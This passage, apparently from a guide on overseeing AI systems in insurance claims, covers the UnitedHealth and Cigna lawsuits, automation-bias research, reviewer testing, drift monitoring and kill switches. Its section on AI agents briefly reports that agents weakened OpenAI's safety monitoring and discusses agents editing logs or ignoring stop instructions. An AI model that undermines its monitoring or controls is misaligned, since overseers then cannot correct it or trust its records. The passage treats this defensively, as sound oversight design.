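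In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. In August 2026 the two sides' lawyers, Morbey and Nicholson (2026), proposed in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* that the remaining plaintiffs have until 29 October to apply to represent a wider class of patients. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth's length-of-stay target

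The second dispute concerns nH Predict, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses for private Medicare Advantage plans. It estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with similar people in a database of six million.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, obtained documents showing that naviHealth required its case managers to keep their patients' combined stays close to the total number of days that nH Predict projected. The stays had to be within 3% of the projection in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Under the 2023 target, if the projections for ten patients added up to 100 days, the ten could stay for at most 101 days in total. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed five extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of four days early.

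Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. UnitedHealth replied that it neither uses the tool to deny care nor rewards staff for denials. It said the target was one of several measures of performance, and that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company's care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, can approve a longer stay but cannot deny one. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, who the company says decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose the date of the next review.

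Both accounts could be true. A physician might make every denial independently while the target influenced which cases reached the physician, how soon, and with what recommendation. Letting staff approve but not deny protects patients only if staff can approve without harming their careers.

In February 2025 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the contract claims continue. These concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents on the purpose of nH Predict and on whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators,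 and of how its AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data.

The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That could mean more wrongful denials or stricter enforcement of the same rules. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. The patients have until 31 December 2026 to apply for class status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

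### Why appeal reversals do not give the error rate

The lawsuit's best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, traces this figure to appeals. According to the complaint, about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

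If an insurer issues 10,000 denials, then at those rates 20 patients appeal and 18 win. Nobody has checked the other 9,980 denials, so the reversal rate is compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked denials were correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. If 1,000 of the 10,000 denials were wrong, 18 of those patients might appeal, along with two of the 9,000 whose denials were correct. The reversal rate on appeal would then be 90%, although only 10% of all denials were wrong. But some people with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can, so the true error rate could also be much higher than 10%.

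An appeal is also an imperfect test of the original decision. An insurer may reverse a correct denial because the patient sent new documents, or because a $350 bill is not worth arguing over. It may also uphold a wrong denial. In a case ProPublica describes, Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

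Potter reports that insurers across Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. At least 9.6% of all denials (0.12 × 0.80) were therefore reversed. If most reversals corrected real mistakes, 9.6% is a rough minimum for the error rate, and even that is high enough to investigate.

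According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low appeal rate doesn't mean customers are satisfied.

To find the error rate, an insurer has to check a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. The checkers need the full file and should not know the original decision. If they find 20 mistakes in 200 denials, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%.

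### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice from a machine or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using student volunteers in a simple flight simulator. When an automated aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it, because the latter were watching the instruments themselves. A claims handler who relies on a fraud score could stop looking for fraud in claims with low scores.

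Experience only partly helps reviewers catch AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

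Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Average accuracy was 73% in that group and 85% in the other, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. All the physicians had completed a course on using AI, so training did not remove the bias.

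People can also underuse good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

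*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference.

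The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved modern language models. Better models are more likely to outperform their reviewers on routine cases, and the analysis found that adding people does harm when the system outperforms them.

### How little of the evidence comes from insurance

None of these experiments involved claims handlers or underwriters, and published trials of how well insurance staff catch AI errors are scarce. The Cigna and UnitedHealth cases provide allegations and internal documents, but no data on what share of errors reviewers caught. The claims experts in *InsClaimBench* judged claims themselves, so their high accuracy does not show how well they would catch a wrong AI answer.

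The evidence is better on how much insurance staff disagree with each other. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurer that gave the same cases to several of its underwriters and the same claims to several of its adjusters. Two underwriters' premiums typically differed by 55%, and two adjusters' valuations by 43%. Executives had expected about 10%. The exercise did not involve AI, but it suggests that a reviewer's change to an AI system's estimate is not necessarily a correction. If one adjuster raises an estimate from €10,000 to €13,000, another might have lowered it to €8,000.

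The effect in the medical results probably has the same direction for claims handlers, who also judge documents under time pressure while seeing a suggested answer, but its size could differ a great deal. Handlers may catch simple errors more often than the radiologists did, because they can check an invoice total exactly, while a radiologist has to interpret a shadow. But handlers also review many more cases a day, which may make them less attentive.

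### Whether review helps or harms

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people are largely unable to provide the oversight such policies require. Green argued that the policies therefore do harm, because they make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and shift the blame for its errors from the officials who chose it to the staff who operate it. Green wanted agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use it.

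This criticism fits an insurer that cites a doctor's signature as proof of review. But it is a reason to test reviewers, and some do well. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they also had the caller's account and the family's records.

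Human overrides can make results worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) looked at US judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and 10% did better.

The examples of the hotline staff and the more successful judges suggest that a reviewer is useful when they know something relevant that the system does not, and weigh it sensibly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) supports this with an experiment on professional radiologists. Seeing the patient's history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing AI predictions did not, on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, although the AI was looking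 at the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists correct these habits, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a person than to both.

For a motor insurer, this favours paying simple windscreen claims automatically and having a person investigate disputed accidents from the beginning, rather than having someone approve thousands of the AI's finished answers. Where the law or the insurer's own minimum standard requires a person to review refusals, the insurer can still choose conditions in which that person is likely to notice errors.

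### Designing the reviewer's job

Reviewers can record a provisional decision before they see the system's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore reduces automation bias, but it risks making reviewers stubborn when the AI is right.

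A trial with a language model found little difference between the two orders. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US clinicians diagnose written cases. Accuracy was 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with ordinary reference sources. The AI was usually right, so following it carried little risk. Making a provisional decision before seeing the AI's opinion is more valuable where the system makes more mistakes or where the insurer doesn't know how many it makes.

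Forming a judgement from scratch also takes longer, and reviewers may dislike it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 participants to choose healthier ingredients for meals, and tested several ways of making them think before accepting AI advice. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest. An insurer could require a provisional decision on all serious cases and on a random fifth of the others.

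The reviewer needs the full case file, including the customer's statement, photographs, invoices and policy wording, as well as the system's summary. If the summary leaves out a second invoice, a reviewer who sees only the summary cannot discover that the payment is too low. The hotline staff could spot wrong scores because they had other information, while Cigna's doctors, according to the former employees, did not look at the patient's file.

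A reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome without asking the manager whose budget pays for it. If the insurer wants a second opinion on large amounts, it should require one whether the reviewer agrees with the system or overrides it, because otherwise agreeing would be less work.

**No penalty for overrides.** UnitedHealth's target shows how a performance measure can discourage reviewers from using their authority to override the system. An insurer should not set targets for agreement with the system, the share of claims refused or average savings. It can instead assess reviewers on whether a later independent check confirms their decisions, so that wrongly overriding the system counts the same as wrongly accepting its decision. The bail study is a reason to give reviewers this feedback regularly, since most of the judges overrode the algorithm without improving on it.

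Independence also matters when two people review the same case. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they would catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, or both start from the same misleading summary, they tend to miss the same errors, and the second review may add little.

**Rotation.** Reviewers who only check AI output may lose the skill they need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The finding supports having reviewers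 settle some claims without AI, for example one day a week. Moving reviewers between types of claim may also keep them attentive, though the evidence for that is indirect and frequent moves would reduce their specialist knowledge.

The physicians in Pakistan had learned about AI and still followed its errors, so a general course is not enough. Training is more useful when it shows reviewers specific mistakes their own system has made, such as the misread hire-car clause, and where in the file they could have seen each one.

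### How many reviewers the work needs

Good conditions do little for a reviewer who has no time. Suppose a larger insurer's systems refer 400 cases a day, and a proper review takes eight minutes. The work takes 400 × 8 = 3,200 minutes, or 53.3 hours. If each reviewer has 6.5 hours a day for cases, after breaks, meetings and training, the insurer needs

53.3 ÷ 6.5 = 8.2 reviewers

so it must have nine on duty. If each reviewer works 220 of the year's 250 working days, it must employ eleven (9 × 250 ÷ 220 = 10.2).

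With only eight reviewers on duty, the team can finish 390 cases a day, and the backlog would grow by ten a day. That backlog may never appear, because reviewers can avoid it by working slightly faster. If a hailstorm brings 600 referrals, nine reviewers have less than six minutes for each unless the insurer brings in other staff or drops some checks.

Halving the review time to four minutes would cut the number of reviewers needed to 4.1. Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization request, according to a report published by PNHP, a US physicians' group. Medical directors there had complained that they could not do the work well in that time.

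The insurer should get the eight-minute figure by timing careful reviewers, but an average can hide cases that take much longer. If a tenth of the cases are injury claims that take 30 minutes and the rest take eight, the average is 10.2 minutes and the insurer needs 10.5 reviewers. If it allows only eight minutes per case, the injury claims are likely to get the least adequate review.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

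An insurer can test how many errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to their work. Staff outside the review team take old claims with verified outcomes, attach wrong AI outputs to them, and mix them in with the reviewers' normal cases. The planted errors should match the kinds the system makes, such as a misread clause, a missing invoice or an injury blamed on the wrong accident. Reviewers should know that the insurer runs such tests but not which cases are tests, and the software must prevent test decisions from reaching customers.

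Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 30 ÷ 50 = 60%. A standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of planted errors and z = 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The insurer can conclude that its reviewers miss a substantial share of errors, but not whether they catch more than half. It would need about 370 planted errors to narrow the margin to five points either way.

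The result also gives little information about individual reviewers. With nine reviewers, each sees five or six of the planted errors. Someone who catches three out of six could have a true catch rate from 19% to 81%, so the insurer should use the test to improve the process rather than to rank staff. Even a rise from 30 to 38 caught errors after a change in the process could be due to chance.

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test session in which every second case is wrong would therefore overstate how well reviewers do in daily work. If the insurer instead spreads 50 planted errors over 20 working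 days, they make up about 0.6% of the 8,000 referrals in that period and hardly change how often reviewers meet an error.

The insurer should also include cases in which it knows the AI output is correct. If reviewers reverse four of 200 such cases, their false reversal rate is 2%. The insurer needs this rate as well as the catch rate, because a reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error.

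### The two readings of a low override rate

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. It is easy to collect, but a low rate can mean that the system is nearly always right or that the reviewers are not really checking. The two insurers in this example have the same override rate on 3,000 refusals and, for simplicity, neither one's reviewers reverse any correct outputs:

| | Good system, careful reviewers | Poor system, careless reviewers |
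|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals by the system | 30 (1%) | 150 (5%) |
| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 18% |
| Overrides | 27 | 27 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Customers still wrongly refused | 3 | 123 |

A high rate is just as ambiguous, since reviewers may be correcting a bad system or reversing a good one.

Planted cases make the override rate informative. Let p be the system's error rate, r the share of errors that reviewers catch, and w the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reverse. The override rate o is then

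o = p × r + (1 − p) × w

which gives

p = (o − w) ÷ (r − w)

If reviewers override 4% of refusals, and the tests give r = 60% and w = 1%, the system's error rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.59, or about 5.1%. The estimate would be 6.7% if r were 46%, the low end of its interval, and 4.2% if r were 72%, the high end. These figures assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the true error rate is higher.

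Override rates for individual reviewers are easier to interpret if the insurer assigns cases at random. If one reviewer then changes 0.2% of 2,000 cases while the rest of the team changes 4%, differences between the cases are unlikely to explain the gap. A manager should have someone else review a sample of that person's cases without seeing the earlier decisions, because the reviewer may be careless, or may be right when the rest of the team is wrong.

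## Monitoring automated decisions and responding to failures

Reviewers can catch errors only in the cases they see. The fictional motor insurer's claims system settles 60,000 claims a year that nobody reviews, so the insurer needs regular measurements to detect failures and a plan for responding to them.

### Six indicators for the claims system

A risk indicator is a regularly measured figure with a threshold at which someone must act. EIOPA expects insurers to choose measures that let them find and correct problems such as drift promptly. IAIS suggests tolerating fewer errors in decisions that directly affect policyholders. Neither gives figures, so the thresholds below are invented. Where a row has two thresholds, the second is the limit and requires stronger action.

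| Indicator | Owner | Frequency | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in a random sample of 500 claims | Head of claims | Monthly | 10; 20 | Find the cause within five working days; stop automatic payment of the affected claim types the same day |
| Errors by customer group | Head of compliance | Quarterly | 4 in a sample of 75 | Have staff check the group's claims before payment until they find the cause |
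| Drift in the inputs (population stability index) | Head of the data team | Monthly | 0.1; 0.25 | Check 100 extra claims of the kind that has become more common; refer all such claims to staff |
| Complaints about automated claims | Head of customer service | Weekly | 3 about the same clause in four weeks | Recheck 50 similar claims |
| Time from start of a fault to discovery | Chief risk officer | After every fault | 1 month; 2 months | Have the sample doubled; order a review of all checks |
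| Vendor changes | Head of IT | Every night | Any unannounced change, or different decisions on more than 1% of test claims | Return to the approved version, or to staff, until the new one passes its tests |

The head of claims has to act on the monthly sample but should not pick or check the claims in it, because a low error count makes the claims department look good. The risk department can do both.

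**Customer groups.** The monthly sample contains too few claims from small groups, so the insurer draws a separate sample of 75 claims a quarter from each group it tracks. Four or more errors in a sample trigger an alarm. This will happen in fewer than 1% of quarters if the group's true error rate is 1%, and in about 95% if the rate is 10%. With ten groups, all with a true error rate of 1%, the insurer can expect a false alarm every three or four years. IAIS suggests a dashboard that tracks such figures over time, so that staff notice a growing gap early.

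The customers who lose out may not belong to a group that discrimination law protects. In September 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported that some motor insurers had made automatic deductions for assumed earlier damage when they settled claims for stolen or written-off cars. Drivers who had looked after their cars lost most. The FCA does not mention AI, and such deductions could come from either staff practice or software. But a model trained on those settlements could learn to make the same deductions, and a comparison by age or sex might not reveal them, so the insurer should also compare results by the condition of the car.

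**Complaints.** The subject of complaints is more informative than their number. Suppose 30 customers a month usually complain about automated claims, and the hire-car fault then underpays 200 customers, of whom 2% complain. These four extra complaints would be within the normal variation around 30, but four complaints about hire cars would stand out if there is usually no more than one. EIOPA considers ordinary complaints procedures sufficient for AI in most cases. Staff only need to add the subject and the system that made the decision to the complaint record.

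**Time to detect.** Slow detection is expensive, and some faults last for years. *SIRA censures NRMA Insurance over CTP benefits error* reports that in August 2020 the Australian insurer found that its claims platform had been miscalculating weekly benefits since 1 December 2017. The insurer estimated that it owed about 2,278 customers A$735,000 before interest, or around A$323 each. This indicator excludes faults that nobody has found, so an insurer that found two faults within a week will look quick to detect them even if a third has been running since last year.

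**Vendor changes.** The insurer runs its 1,000 test claims through the live system every night and compares the decisions with those of the approved version. More than ten differences suggest that the model has changed, even if the vendor hasn't announced it. Liu and Young cite an industry benchmark in which developers each submitted about 20% more changes than a year earlier, while incidents per change rose by 23.5%. Combined, that is about 48% more incidents per developer. AI-written code may be one reason, but Liu and Young also point to more complex systems and faster releases.

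### Sampling decisions that nobody reviewed

The insurer can find the error rate of unreviewed claims only by checking a random sample, and the same is true of denials that nobody appealed. Software should pick the claims, since a person may avoid long files, and the checkers should not see what the system paid.

Suppose the checkers find no errors in 300 claims. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 4.9% (0.99³⁰⁰). The insurer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which allows up to 600 wrong decisions among the 60,000 claims a year. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size approximates this upper limit.

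This assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only 60% of errors planted to test them, the same clean sample means the error rate could be as high as about 1.7%, or nearly 1,000 claims a year.

Results from different months can be combined only if the system has not changed. Checking 500 claims a month for twelve months and finding no errors would put the error rate below 0.05%, or 30 claims a year. But if the vendor replaced the model at the end of September, only the last 1,500 checks apply to the new model, and the upper limit on its error rate is 0.2%, or 120 claims a year.

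The insurer may want to check complex claims more heavily than simple ones, but it must then weight the results by each group's share of all claims. Suppose the system settles 54,000 simple claims and 6,000 complex ones, and the checkers examine 250 of each. They find one error among the simple claims (0.4%) and 15 among the complex ones (6%). Adding the two samples gives 16 errors in 500, or 3.2%. The correct estimate of the overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 6% = 0.96%.

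### Measuring drift

Drift is a change in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that can make its results less accurate. The population stability index (PSI) measures the change in inputs. The insurer sorts claims into categories and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of claims in category i when the insurer approved the system, aᵢ is the share now, and Σ means adding up the results for all categories. The index is zero if no share has changed.

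Suppose assessors took 80% of the damage photographs when the insurer approved the system, and customers took 20%. Now the split is 70% to 30%:

- Assessors: (0.70 − 0.80) × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = 0.013
- Customers: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.041

The PSI is about 0.054. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change. A split of 60% to 40% would give 0.20.

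The rule of thumb does not reflect how many errors a change causes. If the system is wrong on 0.5% of claims with assessors' photographs and 3% of those with customers' photographs, the move from 80/20 to 70/30 raises the overall error rate from 1% to 1.25%. This adds 150 wrong decisions a year, even though the PSI is well below the warning level.

Small samples cause the opposite problem. With ten categories and 100 claims, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. With 5,000 claims, the figure is below 0.002. The insurer should therefore not apply the same threshold to a month of motor claims and a week of claims from one town. It also has to merge any category that is empty in one of the periods with another, because the formula doesn't work with a share of zero.

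A system can become less accurate even when its inputs are stable. If garages raise their labour rates by 15%, customers still send the same kinds of photographs of the same kinds of cars, so the PSI stays near zero, but the system's repair estimates are now too low. The PSI can also stay near zero when combinations of inputs change. For example, young drivers and sports cars may each remain at 20% of policies while more of the young drivers buy sports cars.

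The IAIS suggests automatic alerts for significant changes in the data, and regular retraining and validation. An alert gives the insurer a reason to check some claims, which is the only way to find out whether accuracy has fallen. For repair estimates, the insurer can compare the system's figure with the garage's final invoice within weeks. For a pricing model, the claims that would show whether premiums were too low may take a year or more to arrive, so a change in the data may be the earliest warning.

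### Stopping the system

When a system fails, the insurer has to detect the fault, stop or restrict the system, switch to a fallback, find the affected customers, correct the errors and compensate those customers, report the failure, and revise its limits.

Suppose a new hire-car clause takes effect for all customers on 1 March, and the claims system misreads it. The nightly tests find nothing because the test claims still use the old wording. On 2 April the risk department finishes checking the March sample and reports 25 errors, of which 20 concern hire cars. The total exceeds the limit of 20 errors, so the head of claims stops automatic payment of hire-car claims that day.

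The head of claims should have staff settle claims involving the clause without waiting for someone to explain the suspected fault. About 24 automated claims a day involve the clause, so at €25 each this costs around €600 a day. If the fault is real, leaving the system on costs about €9,200 a day in underpayments and rechecking. Switching to staff is therefore worthwhile even if the chance of a real fault is only about 7%.

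IAIS advises insurers to consider whether they need "kill switches", which stop a system under conditions set in advance. It recommends them particularly where a vendor gives the insurer little access to the system's code and training data. The claims system, for example, normally marks 12 claims a day for refusal, so a switch could hold all its refusals if it marked 30 in one day. A count that high would almost never occur by chance.

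A hailstorm could also trigger that switch, just when the insurer most needs the system. Separate switches for one claim type, for payments above a certain amount and for the whole system are better, because they let the insurer stop only what it has to. Someone on duty must be able to use them at night and at weekends without asking permission, and should face no penalty for a reasonable false alarm. The insurer also has to test the switches, because an untested one may block new decisions but still let out payments approved the day before.

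### Why the fallback may fail

The fallback can be an earlier version of the model, a simple set of rules, another vendor's system or the insurer's own staff. An earlier version helps if an update caused the fault, but not if a change in policy wording caused it. Another vendor's system may run on the same underlying language model and make the same mistake. The IAIS wants insurers to plan for the failure of an AI vendor, including a return to manual work where necessary, and to test the plan regularly.

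The staff can cope with the hire-car fault because the 24 extra claims a day fit within their overtime. If the whole system stopped, they could settle 192 of the 400 claims that arrive each day.

The backlog after a system failure gets larger as automation grows. Suppose the system later settles 90% of claims and the insurer reduces its staff to match. The remaining staff would normally settle 40 claims a day. If the system failed, they could settle 48 with overtime, and 352 customers a day would join the queue. The insurer's written plan would still include the manual fallback, although it could handle only 12% of claims.

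Having enough people is not sufficient if they have lost the skill to do the work unaided, as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have. A handler who joined after the system was introduced may have checked thousands of its payments without ever settling a hire-car claim from the beginning.

To preserve the skill, the insurer can take a random 5% of the claims that the system would have settled and have staff decide them without its help. That is 3,000 claims a year, at a cost of €75,000. The insurer can also use these claims to regularly compare its staff with the system. Twice a year it can switch the system off for a day and count how many claims the staff settle and how many they get wrong. On those days, staff should also work without the system's summaries and fraud scores, which would be unavailable in a real failure.

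Keeping enough claims handlers to cover a complete shutdown would cancel much of the saving from automation, and few insurers would pay for it. It would be cheaper to decide in advance which customers to help first. Staff would give priority to customers who cannot drive to work, and could pay the undisputed part of other claims immediately.

### Finding and repaying customers

Staff can find the affected customers only if the records show which version of the system decided each claim and which clauses it applied. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute recommends logs with the time, the model version and the version of the output. With these logs, the motor insurer finds about 500 hire-car claims from March. Rechecking them costs €12,500 and shows that the insurer owes 200 customers €900 each. Staff should also check refused and abandoned claims, and some from February to confirm that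 the fault started when they think it did.

The search for affected decisions is much larger when an insurer lacks good records or the fault is old. In June 2023 the FCA had Direct Line Group review five years of claims outcomes, according to Insurance Business' *Motorists set to receive £200 million in compensation*.

The insurer should pay customers without waiting for them to ask, since most don't know they lost money. In the UK case of the automatic deductions, the FCA expected about 270,000 motorists to receive £200 million, and insurers had paid £129 million of it by September 2025. MoneySavingExpert (2025), a consumer website, reported that the other £71 million was due by early 2026. The last customers therefore faced a wait of about two years from March 2024, when the FCA published its review of 12 firms. MoneySavingExpert also warned of scammers, so an insurer's letter should give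 customers a way to check that it is real.

Some customers may have received too much. NRMA Insurance did not ask for the money back from the roughly 123 people it had overpaid. Letting customers keep small overpayments is usually sensible, because they did nothing wrong and may have spent the money.

Correcting a failure also means correcting the data. The IAIS wants customers to be able to correct information that an AI system uses about them and to ask for a person to step in. If the fault left a false fraud marker on a customer's file, a payment alone would not prevent another refusal.

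### Reporting the failure and revising the limits

The head of claims reports the fault to the chief risk officer on the first day, with an estimate of its cost and the number of customers affected. The EU's DORA rules require insurers to report major technology incidents to their supervisor, but a misread clause may not count as one if the system stayed secure and available. The insurer should still tell its supervisor about a fault that harmed many customers before the supervisor learns of it from complaints.

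Regulators can still penalise an insurer that reports its own failures. On 31 March 2026 the New South Wales regulator SIRA imposed special licence conditions on NRMA Insurance, which had itself reported several pricing failures in compulsory injury cover for motorists. Some customers had paid premiums that SIRA had not approved, and others had missed discounts or received the wrong refund, according to *SIRA places special licence conditions on NRMA Insurance*. *Regulator raps NRMA Insurance over CTP failings* reports that one condition required an independent review of controls in the premium system.

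In October 2026 SIRA fined the company A$479,500 for eight pricing failures. One data error had overcharged 41,000 policyholders by an estimated A$12.2 million, or about A$298 each, according to Insurance Business' *One data error, $12 million overcharged* (2026). The fine equals about 4% of that overcharge, so repaying customers is likely to cost far more. None of these Australian cases is known to have involved AI, but they show how much damage one error can do when software applies it to every customer.

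NRMA Insurance said that moving to a new technology platform would resolve many of its problems, according to Insurance Business' *Special SIRA licence conditions target NRMA CTP pricing controls*. A move can also create new problems, as it did at Woolworths, an Australian retailer that insures its own workers' injuries (Libatique, 2026, *Woolworths fined maximum penalty after claims system transition goes wrong*). A self-insurer keeps its legal duties when it changes claims administrator, whatever its contract with the administrator says.

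In the last step, the insurer finds out why the fault happened and why it lasted. In the Society of Actuaries Research Institute bulletin, Sheh and Misener note that regulators expect a root cause analysis after a failure in a safety-critical system. At the motor insurer, nobody had told the data team about the new clause. From now on, the insurer requires new test claims whenever policy wording changes. Because the fault lasted 32 days, past the one-month warning, the insurer doubles the sample to 1,000 claims and doubles the thresholds to match. The risk department replaces the guesses in its loss scenario with the actual share of claims affected and cost.

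### What agents add

Each step the windscreen agent takes depends on the one before. If the agent opens the wrong policy at the start, it can carry out every later step correctly and still make the wrong payment. When several agents work together, the cause of a mistake is harder to find. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute describes a demonstration in which one agent split up an actuary's question, sent parts of it to an agent that searched data tables and another that read documents, and combined their answers. A mistake in the final answer could come from any of the three. The insurer therefore has to monitor individual steps as well as results. For example, it can track how often an agent opens the wrong policy or repeats an action.

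Access rights determine how much harm a mistake can do. The windscreen agent needs to read policies but not change them. Rights can also be dangerous in combination. If one agent can change customers' bank details and another can pay claims, together they can send money to the wrong account, which neither could do alone. IAIS suggests separating critical parts of a system so that one failure does less damage.

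No AI agent should be able to change its own rights, its limits or the software that monitors it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

Logs are unreliable as evidence if the agent can edit them. The insurer should keep them in a separate system where the agent's software can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Administrators who are not responsible for the agent should run this system. Each entry can include a checksum, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If anyone later alters an entry, it will no longer match the checksum in the next one.

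Even a log that nobody can alter may be missing actions that were never recorded. Staff should compare it every day with the payment system's records. If the payment system made 243 payments and the log contains 240, someone has to trace the other three.

To stop an agent, the insurer should withdraw its access rights, which works even if the agent does not follow an instruction to stop. This can leave work half done, so the staff who take over need a list of unfinished cases. For example, the agent may have ordered a windscreen but not told the customer where to take the car.

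### Expanding and withdrawing automation

If the insurer wants to raise the system's payment limit from €3,000 to €5,000, it starts the process from the beginning for claims in the new range. Good results on smaller claims are weak evidence for larger ones, which more often involve injuries or disputes.

| Stage for claims of €3,000 to €5,000 | Evidence needed to move to the next stage |
|---|---|
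| Staff decide without seeing the system's decision | The system makes at most 13 errors in 1,000 claims |
| System decides, and staff approve each payment | Three months without a new kind of serious error |
| System pays, and staff check one claim in five afterwards | Six months with every indicator below its threshold, and a successful day without the system |
| System pays, with the normal sample | None, as this is the last stage |

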